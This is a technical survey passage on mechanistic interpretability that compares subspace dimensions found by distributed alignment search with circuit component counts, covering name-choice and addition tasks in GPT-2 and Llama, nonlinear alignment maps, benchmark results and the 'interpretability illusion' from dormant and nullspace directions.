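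These dimension counts are not comparable with Alpaca's, because the subspace has to distinguish among concepts drawn from a set of 1,854 objects rather than between yes and no. The count also varied little with the width of the model. It was 1,250 in Llama-3.1 8B, whose state has 4,096 dimensions, and 1,537 in Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model, where it was three quarters of the state's 2,048 dimensions. The count may reflect the number and variety of the concepts more than the size of the network.

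As a control, Xu and colleagues deleted random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. This did little damage even at 2,048 dimensions, a quarter of the largest model's state, so a large k doesn't guarantee a large effect.

Boundless DAS is also still in use. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, applied it to texts in which a technician goes by "they", a customer goes by "she", and the model must choose a pronoun for the technician. They looked for a subspace for each of three possible influences on that choice: the pronoun given for the technician, the most recent pronoun, and the stereotype for the occupation. The method learns a width for each subspace, but they report their results as accuracies.

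Their study shows why one can't just add up the dimensions of different subspaces. After training, they froze each rotation and tested it on data designed to isolate a different influence. In Gemma-2-9B, the rotation for the most recent pronoun scored 99% on the data for its own influence and 0% on the data for the stereotype. The rotations for the technician's given pronoun and for the stereotype were much harder to tell apart. In OLMo-2-13B, their scores on the three datasets were 54%, 56% and 80% for the given pronoun and 54%, 61% and 82% for the stereotype. Trinley and colleagues concluded that these two subspaces overlap. If so, adding their dimensions would count the shared directions twice. Similar scores are indirect evidence of overlap, though, and measuring the angles between the subspaces would test it more directly.

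### How k depends on the permitted maps

So far the coordinates have come from a rotation, whose axes are perpendicular. A rotation is one kind of alignment map, an invertible function that turns the state into new coordinates so that an experimenter can swap some of them and convert the result back. Allowing other kinds of alignment map can change k even if the network stays the same.

Suppose a two-dimensional state stores p along (1, 0) and q along (0.6, 0.8), which are not perpendicular. To keep the source's q from interfering, a rotated swap for p has to use the direction perpendicular to q's, (0.8, −0.6). If p is 0 in the base and 1 in the source, and q is 0 in both, the swap moves the state from (0, 0) to (0.64, −0.48). This state encodes p = 1 and q = −0.6, so the swap transfers p but also changes q. Swapping both dimensions would replace q entirely with the source's value. No choice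 of k therefore isolates p under a rotation, but a linear map with non-perpendicular axes can isolate it in one dimension.

Now suppose the variable is the state's distance from the origin, and the state's angle holds something else. If the base is at (1, 0) and the source is at (0, 2), transferring only the distance should give (2, 0). Swapping the first coordinate gives (0, 0), swapping the second gives (1, 2), and swapping both gives (0, 2), which has the wrong angle. No straight axis, slanted or not, works for every pair of states. If the map converts the state to a distance and an angle, swapping one coordinate, the distance, is enough.

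Networks compute nonlinear functions, and some evidence suggests that they store certain quantities nonlinearly, so there is reason to allow nonlinear maps. Geiger and colleagues noted that a rotation would give an imperfect IIA for such a quantity, and that an invertible nonlinear map might suit it better. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak conditions, an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm.

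Their main conditions are that different inputs produce different hidden states in the network (input-injectivity) and that, at each layer, every output can be produced from some hidden state (output-surjectivity). Their formal definition of an alignment also requires the network and the algorithm to give the same answers on ordinary inputs.

This is possible because the map can act as a lookup table. Every input produces a distinct state, so a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the state, compute the algorithm's variable for that input, and write the result into a separate coordinate. Swapping that coordinate usually creates a combination that no real input produces. The map can convert this combination back into any unused state, including one that makes the later layers give the answer the algorithm predicts. Output-surjectivity ensures that such a state exists, so the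 map itself can perform the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed that this can happen with trainable maps by repeating the hierarchical equality experiment with nonlinear ones. With rotations, the two matching variables had been easy to find in the first layer and nearly absent from the third. With the more powerful nonlinear maps, this difference between layers disappeared, and IIA exceeded 80% even in networks with random weights.

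Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on the task of choosing between two names. Randomly initialized models reached an IIA of 100%, as did the smallest trained models, which can't do the task. The map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed, so a map's complexity may carry information that its accuracy doesn't. But they know of no principled way to trade complexity against accuracy, which is the dilemma in their title.

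With unrestricted maps, k also loses its meaning. A single real number can label any finite set of values, so a flexible enough map can fit any variable into one coordinate, and k would be 1 for every variable in every network. The complexity would move into the map, which k doesn't count. This already happens to a lesser degree with rotations, since specifying even one direction in a 4,096-dimensional state takes thousands of numbers.

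A report of a dimension should therefore state which maps the search allowed. Using only rotations assumes that the network stores the variable in a linear subspace, perpendicular to the variables that the swap should leave alone. If that assumption is wrong, the search may return too large a k or miss the variable. But restricting the search to rotations also leaves much less room for spurious results.

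### Networks with random weights

One can test how much freedom remains by running DAS on a network that has learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues did this with equality networks that had random weights and performed at chance, varying the width of the hidden layer. DAS could not raise the IIA in narrow networks, but the IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input.

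Geiger and colleagues took the experiment as a check that DAS cannot build entirely new behavior out of random structure. The rise with width is still a concern, because a wider layer contains more random directions, and some of them will happen to affect the output usefully. The same k is therefore weaker evidence in a wide layer than in a narrow one, unless a random network of the same width fails the test.

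Wu and colleagues ran this comparison on a randomly initialized LLaMA-7B, the architecture on which Alpaca is based. The random model got almost none of the price questions right. Boundless DAS on its first layer produced IIAs between 0% and 69%, depending on the token. Always giving the most common answer would score 66%. At sites near 66%, the subspace made "yes" and "no" more likely without distinguishing between them. Wu and colleagues could find subspaces that did the same for "dog" and "give".

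The random model's result also failed to generalize. Its IIA fell to 0% on every robustness check, and also when the subspace was moved to a random model with a different seed. In the trained Alpaca, IIA stayed high with a new price bracket. It was 83% with irrelevant sentences in front of the question, and also 83% when the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". Together with the random-rotation test, this is strong evidence that the Alpaca subspaces depend on something the model learned.

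It is weaker evidence that the model uses them the way the algorithm describes. A trained network has learned many directions, and a search can combine two that the network never connects. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found such combinations in trained language models, even when the search was limited to linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

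## One behavior measured both ways

Researchers have rarely measured the same behavior by both component count and subspace dimension. The best-studied cases are a name-choosing task in GPT-2 small and addition in the Llama models. In both, the dimension is smaller than the component count, but part of the difference arises because the two figures usually cover different parts of the computation.

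### Choosing between two names

Wang and colleagues call their task indirect object identification. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with the indirect object, Mary, rather than the subject, John. They built such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

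A simple algorithm solves the task by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Three groups of attention heads roughly match these steps. Duplicate token heads, active at the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this signal to the last token, where it makes later heads attend less to both occurrences of "John". Name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

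The circuit has four more groups, two of which help detect the repetition by another route. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, which works against the right answer. Backup name movers do little until an experimenter disables the regular name movers, and then they take over the copying. These backups make the count ambiguous because they matter for explaining the damaged model but hardly matter when the model runs normally.

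The circuit's seven groups contain 26 heads in total, 18% of all the heads in the model. Wang and colleagues also count each head separately at each token position, and by that count the circuit is 1.1% of the total. The circuit performs most of the task, though it failed their hardest tests for completeness.

Measuring the same behavior in dimensions requires a causal variable. The obvious candidate is name position, meaning whether the repeated name came first or second. Wu, Geiger and colleagues used DAS to look for a single direction that carries this variable in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). In the sentence above, the repeated name came second. If the source sentence is "When Tom and Anna went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", the repeated name came first. Replacing the original sentence's name position with the source's should make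 the model treat Mary as the repeated name and answer "John".

Wu and colleagues trained on 200 pairs of sentences from two templates and tested on a third. One direction in the residual stream at the last token, just after layer 8 (counting from 0), reached an IIA of about 70%. The model itself gets 96% of the sentences right. Many other sites scored about 0%, so a swap with no effect does not add to the IIA here.

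The same method shows where the signal enters. The best direction had an IIA of 11% just before layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention heads, and 69% after the whole layer. The heads therefore add most of the signal in layer 8, but some arrives from earlier layers. Earlier tokens held almost none of it. Even when Wu and colleagues joined the states of sixteen earlier tokens, the IIA was 3%. It was 4% in the MLP's hidden layer, although Makelov and colleagues had found that a direction there could shift the model's preference between the names.

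### Splitting the direction among heads

Each layer of GPT-2 small has twelve heads with 64 dimensions each. Wu and colleagues first trained a direction inside each layer-8 head separately, and every head had an IIA of 0%. They then joined the twelve heads and left out one at a time. Leaving out head 6 or head 10 reduced the IIA most. This agrees with Wang and colleagues, whose circuit includes both as S-inhibition heads. But heads 6 and 10 together scored less than 20%, and Wu and colleagues concluded that the full effect depends on all twelve heads.

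This seems to contradict a circuit that contains only two S-inhibition heads from that layer. Much of the disagreement may come from how IIA is scored. The right name leads by 3.56 logits on average, and a swap counts only if it puts the other name ahead. A head that narrowed the gap by one logit would make a real contribution but still score 0%. The zeros therefore show that no single head is enough to change the answer, though the heads may still carry the information.

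Layer 7 probably matters too, because it contains the circuit's other two S-inhibition heads, 3 and 9. Swapping only heads in layer 8 leaves the signal from layer 7 at its base value, which pushes the answer back toward the original name. Swapping along a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 changes both layers' contributions at once, which would help explain why it works better than swapping all the layer 8 heads together.

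Mueller and colleagues used a graded score in their benchmark instead of an all-or-nothing one. They modeled the logit gap as a linear function of two variables, the subject's position and the subject's identity, and measured how closely swaps in the four S-inhibition heads reproduced the model's predictions. When they swapped only whole heads, the best assignment gave position to three heads (3 and 9 in layer 7, and 6 in layer 8) and identity to head 10 in layer 8. The mean squared errors were 2.45 for position and 2.82 for identity. Swapping learned directions within the heads reduced them to 2.20 and 2.08. The improvement was larger for identity, but even 2.08 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 1.4 logits.

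The 26 heads perform most of the task, from detecting the repetition to copying the name, while the direction carries one intermediate result at one place. Swapping the direction has an effect only because the later name movers read it. It would therefore be misleading to say that the mechanism has 26 components but one dimension. For name position alone, it is fairer to compare the one direction with the three or four heads that write most of the signal, or with all twelve heads of layer 8 to capture the full effect available in that layer.

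The figure of one dimension also depends on the method. Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS, which learns the width of the subspace, on the joined heads of layer 8. It kept 14.88% of the 768 dimensions, or about 114, for the same yes-or-no variable, and was about as accurate for name position as ordinary DAS with one dimension. This is direct evidence that a learned width can greatly exceed the number of dimensions a variable needs. The wider subspace was also spread much more evenly across the heads than the single direction was, so it would give a less clear ranking of the heads.

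The name that the model outputs is harder to measure. Wu and colleagues used 20 possible names and a 20-dimensional subspace of the joined heads in layer 9. Swapping this subspace scored only 13%, while swapping the heads' entire output scored 0%. Head 9, the strongest name mover, mattered most but scored 0% alone, and it took up to eleven heads to come close to 13%. Because that effect is still weak, the head count is a poor measure of a working mechanism's size. One likely reason for the low score is that another name mover, in layer 10, still copies the base sentence's name after the swap. Twenty dimensions may also be too few, because Boundless DAS did better with about 360.

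### Addition as thousands of rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =", using only problems that the model solved correctly. Their circuit, made of MLP layers and a few attention heads, reached an average faithfulness of 0.96 over the four basic operations. The heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer.

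They then patched the neurons in those MLP layers one at a time and ranked them by their effect. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep faithfulness high, or about 3,200 neurons over sixteen layers. About 45% of the neurons important for one operation were not important for any other.

Many of these neurons respond to patterns that a person can recognize. One neuron in layer 24 is most active in subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues wrote an automatic procedure that compared the problems that most activate each neuron with the problems that fit a given pattern. They counted an overlap above 60% as a match, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one pattern. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of unrelated rules that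 each make the right answer slightly more likely.

### Addition on a few circles

Other researchers describe addition using a few periodic dimensions. Feucht and colleagues report that Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) and several other groups found that language models represent numbers as positions on circles. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × n/T, so numbers that differ by T fall on the same point. The periods these groups found include 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

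For example, on the circle with period 10, the number 22 sits at 72 degrees, together with 2, 12 and 32. The circle with period 100 separates these four numbers, but it puts 22 and 23 only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could make them hard to tell apart. The circle with period 2 puts 22 and 23 on opposite sides, so the circles with shorter periods add precision to the rough answer from those with longer periods.

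Each circle needs two dimensions, one for the cosine of the angle and one for the sine. The exception is period 2, which needs only one dimension because it only distinguishes even from odd numbers. The six circles therefore take up eleven dimensions.

Feucht and colleagues found these circles in Llama-3.1-8B with linear probes trained on prompts of the form "a + b =". They also ran DAS for the sum and found a 16-dimensional subspace, just after the MLP of layer 18, that gave an IIA of 96.6% and overlapped substantially with the circles. Sixteen was the largest dimension they tried, and the largest usually did best, so 16 is not a minimum, and accuracy may not level off there.

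The model uses the same representation for questions about months. When asked what month is six months after August, it treats August as 8, computes 14, and later converts 14 to February. Swapping the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Over many pairs, the swap worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without it.

The circles alone gave less reliable control. When Feucht and colleagues moved the state to a new position on each circle, they had to enlarge the circles tenfold to change the answers, and this still largely failed on some prompts. So the eleven directions carry much of the sum, but later layers may also depend on something else.

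Feucht and colleagues also counted neurons, using the DAS subspace to choose them. Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. They measured how much of each vector's length lay within the subspace for the sum, and kept the neurons that scored above 0.4, a threshold they set by eye. This left 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer.

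Setting those 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. Most of the new errors in the second case involved two large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons that write to the larger circles.

The 28 neurons form groups that match the circles. Six of them fire with period 5 and write to the period-5 circle. Each contributes a vector in that circle's plane, and the six sum to a vector at roughly the right angle. Two others write along the single direction for period 2, one responding to odd sums and the other to even sums. At this one layer, the two measures are fairly close, with 28 neurons and at most 16 dimensions.

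### Whether the two accounts of addition conflict

The neuron counts are compatible because 3,200 covers sixteen layers and 28 covers one. The counts per layer are 200 and 28, and the two groups selected neurons differently. Nikankin and colleagues wanted every neuron with a large effect on the answer, while Feucht and colleagues wanted those that write to one subspace. The 86% accuracy was measured with every other layer intact, so it is not the accuracy of a model with only 28 working neurons.

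Some neurons fit both descriptions. A neuron that responds to even sums follows a simple rule about numbers and also writes to the period-2 direction. The neuron for answers between 150 and 180 is harder to place on a circle with a period of 100 or less, but it sits in layer 24, several layers after the model has computed the sum. The model still has to turn positions on several circles into one number token, and rules about ranges might help it do that. If so, the two accounts would partly describe successive stages of the computation. This is a conjecture, because Feucht and colleagues did not study how the later layers convert the sum.

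The two studies differ on how organized the mechanism is. Nikankin and colleagues describe the heuristics as unrelated and regard the periodic dimensions as one part of a more complex mechanism. But in layer 18, the neurons for each period combine their outputs to give one angle, and the same neurons help with addition, months, weekdays and hours. That looks more like a shared procedure than a collection of separate rules, at least for addition in that layer. One could test this by checking which of the 28 neurons are among the 200 most important in layer 18, and which heuristics the automatic procedure assigns to them. The studies used slightly different versions of Llama, so the test would first require repeating one study on the other's version.

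### Newer neuron counts

A component count also depends on how good the search is. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They counted a neuron separately at each token position and found that about 200 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the behavior.

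Earlier researchers had often used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as the components, which made circuits about 100 times larger. This is probably because the original axes matter in an MLP's hidden layer but not in the residual stream, which receives the output.

The rest of the improvement came from a better way of estimating each neuron's effect. Neuron circuits were somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features when found with an older method, integrated gradients. The difference disappeared with a newer method, RelP, though the model had not changed. A component count, like a learned subspace dimension, is therefore an upper limit that can fall as search methods improve.

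When Arora and colleagues kept edges between neurons instead of neurons alone, they needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness just above 0.8 on the same behavior. A behavior that needs only 200 neurons can still have a large mechanism if an explanation has to cover how those neurons affect one another.

They also traced a single question, the capital of the state containing Dallas, to 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these by hand for their especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations in five of the groups changed the model's top answer. Changing the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. As with a single direction, being able to control an answer through one neuron does not mean that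 the neuron computes the answer alone.

### Benchmark scores for circuits and subspaces

Mueller and colleagues built the MIB benchmark to make such results comparable. One track scores methods for finding circuits, and the other scores methods for finding causal variables.

The circuit track measures every circuit's size in edges. A whole component counts as all its outgoing edges, and one of its d dimensions counts as 1/d of that. Each method produces circuits at a range of sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges upward. One of the scores, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve of faithfulness against size and a line at the ideal value of 1, so lower is better.

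On the two-name task in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75 and the best methods scored 0.02 to 0.03, where lower is better. A method would score about 0.03 if its circuits reproduced none of the model's behavior with less than 3% of the edges and all of it with 3% or more. This suggests that a few percent of the edges are enough, but the score combines results from circuits of many sizes, so it does not give one component count. Circuits made of whole components scored much worse, at best 0.27, because each component includes many edges that the task doesn't need.

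The variable track compares DAS with four alternatives. One swaps the whole state. The other three each learn a subset to swap, chosen from the state's original coordinates (called neurons in the benchmark), its principal components, or the features of a sparse autoencoder. DAS usually did best, which Mueller and colleagues take as evidence that learned directions are generally better units than the original coordinates. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than those coordinates, and often slightly worse.

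A follow-up competition tested whether other researchers could do better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports ten methods from the teams. For circuits, the best distance on the two-name task stayed at 0.02, where there was little room to improve. One submission combined several search methods and did well on the benchmark's other circuit score, which rewards performance instead of similarity to the model. Its average faithfulness across sizes was 2.43, so its circuits gave the right name a much larger advantage than the full model did. Leaving out parts that lower the right answer's score, such as the negative name movers, can increase the advantage in this way.

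The gains were larger for causal variables. One team added nonlinear functions to DAS during training. The table compares this version with the benchmark's original methods on Llama-3.1 8B. Each cell gives the average IIA across layers, then the IIA at the best layer.

| Method | A city's continent | A city's country | Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question |
|---|---|---|---|
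| Nonlinear version of DAS | 83%, 89% | 70%, 78% | 81%, 94% |
| DAS | 75%, 83% | 58%, 64% | 77%, 91% |
| Original coordinates | 68%, 80% | 53%, 59% | 66%, 73% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 64%, 72% | 50%, 57% | 58%, 65% |
| Principal components | 62%, 74% | 48%, 54% | 53%, 74% |
| Whole state | 53%, 62% | 47%, 53% | 46%, 68% |

A simpler version, with one nonlinear function and no extra layer, did about equally well on the cities. It did not improve on DAS for the carried 1 in two-digit addition, where DAS had reached only 65% at its best layer. Arad and colleagues ask for further controls because of the problem with flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues identified. They also say the extra layer operates only during training. If so, some of the gain may come from finding a better linear subspace, which would be less worrying than a map that computes the variable itself.

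MIB includes the two-name task and addition in both tracks, but its results don't show how the two measures of size compare. The circuit track penalizes large circuits, while IIA has no penalty for swapping more dimensions. For the multiple-choice answer itself, swapping the whole state reached 100% at the best layer, so a high score for that variable isn't evidence that it needs few dimensions.

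The following table lists the cases in which researchers have reported both a component count and a dimension. The accuracies for the two come from different tests, so similar percentages are not directly comparable. An ablation test measures whether the chosen components can preserve the model's normal answer, while IIA measures whether a swap can change the answer to a particular new one.

| Behavior | Model | Components | Dimensions | Accuracy | What each figure leaves out |
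|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names | GPT-2 small | 26 heads for the task | 1 for name position, after layer 8 | Heads: most of the behavior. Direction: IIA of 70% | Heads: the MLP layers. Direction: detecting the repetition and copying the name |
| The name to be output | GPT-2 small | Up to 11 heads in layer 9 | 20 | IIA of about 13% for the heads and subspace together | Both: copying by heads in other layers |
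| Addition | Llama-3.1-8B | 28 neurons in layer 18 | 16 | Neurons: 86% correct, against 95% for the intact model. Subspace: IIA of 97% | Neurons: all other layers. Subspace: how the neurons compute the sum |
| Adding up to 12 months to a month | Llama-3.1-8B | The same 28 neurons | 8 | Neurons: 78% correct, against 81% for the intact model. Subspace: IIA of 85%, with offsets up to 24 months | Neurons: all other layers. Subspace: how later layers turn the sum into a month |

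## How patching one direction can wake a pathway the model leaves unused

DAS keeps a direction if swapping along it changes the output in the predicted way. Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction can pass this test even when the network does not use it for the behavior, and called this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed DAS, disputed both the name and the evidence.

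### How the effect arises

A swap along one direction can change the output only if the base and source states differ along that direction and moving the state along it can affect the output. A direction that the network uses for the variable meets both conditions. But a direction can also meet them by combining two unrelated directions, one along which the states differ and one that can affect the output.

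Let u be a direction that separates the inputs but lies in the nullspace of the weights that read the state. Those weights map u to zero, so moving the state along u has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. Let w be a dormant direction, which hardly varies on ordinary inputs but would change the output if something moved the state along it. Take both to have length 1 and to be perpendicular, and combine them as

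v = (u + w)/√2.

Suppose the source and base states differ by δ along u and not at all along w. Along v they then differ by δ/√2, so the swap adds

(δ/√2) · v = (δ/2) · u + (δ/2) · w

to the base state. The later weights ignore the part along u. The part along w changes the output, even though the two inputs had the same value there. In effect, the swap has converted variation along u into movement along w.

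Swapping along u alone would have no effect because the later weights map u to zero, and swapping along w alone would have none because the two states have the same value there. Swapping the whole plane that contains u and w also has no effect, since each direction then takes its own source value. The swap has an effect only when it changes the values along u and w together in a fixed ratio.

An equal mix of the two directions has the largest effect. If v = u cos α + w sin α, patching along v moves the activation along the dormant direction w by δ cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search that rewards large changes in the output therefore tends to favor such mixtures wherever both directions exist.

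### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number. For an input x, its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is always 0 but has an output weight of 2. The third carries x to the output.

Let the base input be x = 1 and the source input be x′ = 5. Along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the base state has coordinate 0.71 and the source state has coordinate 3.54. Multiplying the direction by the difference, 2.83, gives (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the base state gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

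| What the swap replaces | Hidden state afterward | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Judged by the output alone, swapping the mixed direction works as well as swapping the third unit. But it leaves the third unit at its base value, 1, and the extra 4 comes from a unit that is 0 on every real input. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) points out that swapping the mixed direction has exactly the same effect here as swapping the whole state, so the size of the effect doesn't reveal the problem either.

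### The roles depend on the axes

Makelov and colleagues also describe a weakness of their own example, which is that rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles. They take the mixed direction as one of three new perpendicular axes:

| New axis | State's coordinate for input x | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71x | 1.41 |
| (−1, 1, −2)/√6 | −1.22x | 0 |
| (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | 1.73 |

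The network still computes x, since 0.71 × 1.41 ≈ 1, but the mixed direction now looks like the one that carries the signal. The axis with weight 0 is disconnected, and the axis whose coordinate is always 0 is dormant. The original third unit, (0, 0, 1), is now a mixture of these two axes, so swapping it appears to work by activating a dormant direction.

Wu and colleagues make a similar point with a different rotation, in which the network computes x − x + x. Swapping along the mixed direction changes the first term and gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, while swapping the third unit changes the last term and gives 1 − 1 + 5 = 5. On this view, the network copies its input in two ways, and a third contribution cancels one of the copies. But the two copies are not independent routes to the right answer, because swapping both at once gives 5 − 1 + 5 = 9, whereas swapping the whole state gives 5.

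Inputs and outputs alone therefore can't determine which direction is the real one. To call the mixed direction misleading, we need a reason to treat the original units as meaningful parts. Makelov and colleagues accept this and argue that there is such a reason in transformers. In the cases they studied, the equivalent rotation would have to mix an MLP layer's neurons with activations elsewhere in the model. Attention heads and MLP layers seem to do different kinds of work, so an explanation that blends them would be less natural. This argument relies on findings from other circuits and is weaker than a proof.

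### An MLP layer between two groups of heads

The hidden layer of an MLP is a likely place for this effect. In GPT-2 small, this layer has 3,072 neurons, and its output matrix maps them to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. The matrix's nullspace therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the hidden layer's total.

Suppose some heads write a variable into the residual stream, later heads read it, and an MLP layer between them plays no part in the behavior. The MLP layer still receives the residual stream, so its neurons vary with the variable. Some of that variation falls in the nullspace of the layer's output matrix, so the layer contains a disconnected direction. The output matrix can also write along any direction in the residual stream, including the one the later heads read, so some pattern of neuron activity would affect those heads even if it rarely occurs on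 ordinary inputs. That pattern is a dormant direction.

The nonlinear function could undermine this argument by destroying the variation before it reaches the nullspace. Makelov and colleagues checked this on web text by measuring how well the geometry of the neurons' inputs predicts the geometry of their outputs within the nullspace. A linear fit explained at least about 80% of the variance in every layer except the first, so most of the information seems to survive.

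Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. The MLP of layer 8 sits between the S-inhibition heads of layers 7 and 8 and the name movers of layers 9 and 10, and Wang and colleagues had found that it did not contribute significantly. Makelov and colleagues used DAS at the last token to find one direction for name position in that MLP's hidden layer and another in the residual stream just after the MLP.

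The base and source sentences differed only in the order of the first two names. For example, the base might be "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and the source would begin "Then, John and Mary". A successful patch makes the model answer "John" instead of "Mary". The test sentences used a template, names, objects and places that did not appear in training.

The main measure is the fractional logit difference decrease,

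1 − (gap after the swap)/(gap before the swap),

where the gap is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, 3.3 on average. A score of 0% means that the gap stayed the same, and 50% means that it halved. At 100% the two names are level, and above that the wrong name is ahead. A negative score means that the swap widened the gap. The table also gives the share of answers that changed to the wrong name.

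| What the swap replaces | Decrease in the gap | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden layer of the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only its nullspace part | 0% | 0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its nullspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
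| Only its nullspace part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Swapping the entire hidden layer slightly helped the model, but swapping along one direction in that layer nearly halved the gap. Removing the part of this direction that the output matrix cannot transmit cut the direction's effect by more than two thirds. The two parts of the direction had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mix that the theory predicts.

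The residual-stream direction kept about 90% of its effect in the corresponding test. Its "nullspace" is only approximate, because every direction in the residual stream can affect some later part of the model. Makelov and colleagues used the directions that don't affect where three name mover heads attend. Those directions can still affect other heads, which may be why the nullspace part alone had a small effect.

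Other evidence favors the residual-stream direction. Without training on any swaps, Makelov and colleagues calculated the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, where 1 means identical and two random directions would score about 0.03. Swapping along the calculated direction reduced the gap by 111.5%. They also found that only the heads already known to signal name position had output along the learned direction that depended on the order of the names.

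In normal runs, by contrast, the MLP's output hardly varied with name order along the direction the name movers respond to. After the swap it varied strongly, as one would expect if the swap had switched on an unused pathway.

Makelov and colleagues also generated random weights for an MLP of the same size, searched its neurons for a direction, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This reduced the gap even more than the direction in the trained MLP did. The existence of such a direction therefore depends more on the layer's position between the two groups of heads than on what the layer has learned.

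### Larger subspaces

Makelov and colleagues repeated the search with 100 dimensions, in case the MLP stores name position in many dimensions and a single direction gives a distorted view of it. Swapping the 100-dimensional MLP subspace reduced the gap by 62% and flipped 13% of the answers, somewhat better than the single direction. They then split each of its 100 directions into a nullspace part and a remainder, and swapped the 200-dimensional subspace that these parts span.

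The larger subspace contains the smaller one, but patching it had an effect of only 17% and flipped 2% of answers. The same enlargement raised the effect of the residual-stream subspace from 190% to 200%. The MLP result matches the three-unit network, where swapping along the mixed direction works but swapping the first two units together does not. Once the disconnected and dormant parts can each take their own source values, variation in one no longer moves the other.

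This complicates a search for the smallest sufficient k. Here the added dimensions removed most of the effect without bringing in another variable, because the sentences differed only in name order. One would normally expect a subspace that transfers a variable to keep doing so as dimensions are added, at least until the swap begins to disturb other variables.

### Changing facts and editing weights

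The second experiment tested GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts that the model recalled correctly, covering eight kinds of relation. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP's hidden layer, at the last token of the subject's name, to make the model give one subject's answer for the other, such as "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower.

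Patching along the learned directions often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the nullspace part of each direction. Swapping the layer's entire hidden state had hardly any effect. The difference between the two subjects' states had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the nullspace part and about 0.4 with the rest of the direction. The pattern matches the name task, but the effect on the answers was much stronger.

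They connected this to ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues (2022) for changing a single fact by editing a model's weights. ROME replaces an MLP's output matrix W with W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For a hidden state h, this rank-one edit adds the vector a, scaled by b · h, to the layer's output.

A swap along v also adds one vector to the layer's output,

(v · (h_s − h_b)) · Wv,

where h_b and h_s are the base and source states. To get the same output from an edit, one can set a equal to this vector and choose b so that b · h_b = 1. The edited layer then gives, on the base input, exactly the output that the swap would have produced at that token. Unlike a swap, the edit stays in place for every token, so it might have behaved differently overall. In practice, the two changed the model's answers at nearly the same rate.

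Makelov and colleagues also did the reverse, approximating ROME's own edits with an intervention along a single direction. They had to drop the requirement that the direction have length 1, because swaps along unit-length directions were too weak. The approximation was close in layers 20 to 35. Without the nullspace part, it produced less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the new answer's probability.

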